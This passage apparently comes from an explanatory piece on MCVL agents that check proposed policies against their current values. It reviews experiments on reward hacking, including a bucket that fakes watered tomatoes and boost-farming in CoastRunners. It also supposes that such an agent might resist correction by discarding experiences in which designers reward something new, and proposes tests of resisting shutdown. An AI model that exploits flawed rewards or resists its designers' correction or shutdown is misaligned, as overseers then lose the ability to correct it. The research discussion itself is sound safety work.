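In further experiments, an MCVL agent that checked its values after each training step, instead of forecasting many steps ahead, did not reliably avoid cheating. By the time its behaviour changed, its reward model and value function already favoured the new behaviour. Without initial training on honest data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent. Keeping the initial reward model fixed, however, worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection therefore came from learning a good reward model first,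 and the check mattered most where that model contained errors.

In the task closest to Hibbard's problem, the agent should water tomatoes in a garden. A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, much as a delusion box would. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when its simulations used a model that tracked the real state of the garden. This supports Hibbard's claim that an agent with an accurate model has no use for the illusion. The experiment didn't test the hardest part of his proposal, because the researchers supplied the model, whereas Hibbard's agent would have to learn it and then find the variable that represents watered tomatoes.

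The agent used a learned model for its simulations only in the box-pushing world, where it still performed well. In the other tasks, it used the true rules of the environment. Checking experiences also slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. Larger environments would make both the learned model and the extra calculation more demanding.

MCVL also preserves mistakes in the agent's initial values. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent can earn points by collecting boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If its reward model has already learned to reward boosts, the check will accept policies that collect them. An MCVL agent might resist correction, as other current-utility agents do, by discarding experiences in which its designers reward something new.

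The results from the seven tasks concern corrupted rewards and observations. They don't cover survival or resource seeking, because no task lets the agent disable an off switch or take resources from others. Apparently no one has published a test of a large AI system with a utility function defined over its own learned model. Such a test would need a system that plans with that model, a way to find the designers' goal among the model's hidden states, and an opportunity for the system to fake its observations. Researchers could then compare the system with a reward maximiser that uses the same model, and give both a chance to resist shutdown.
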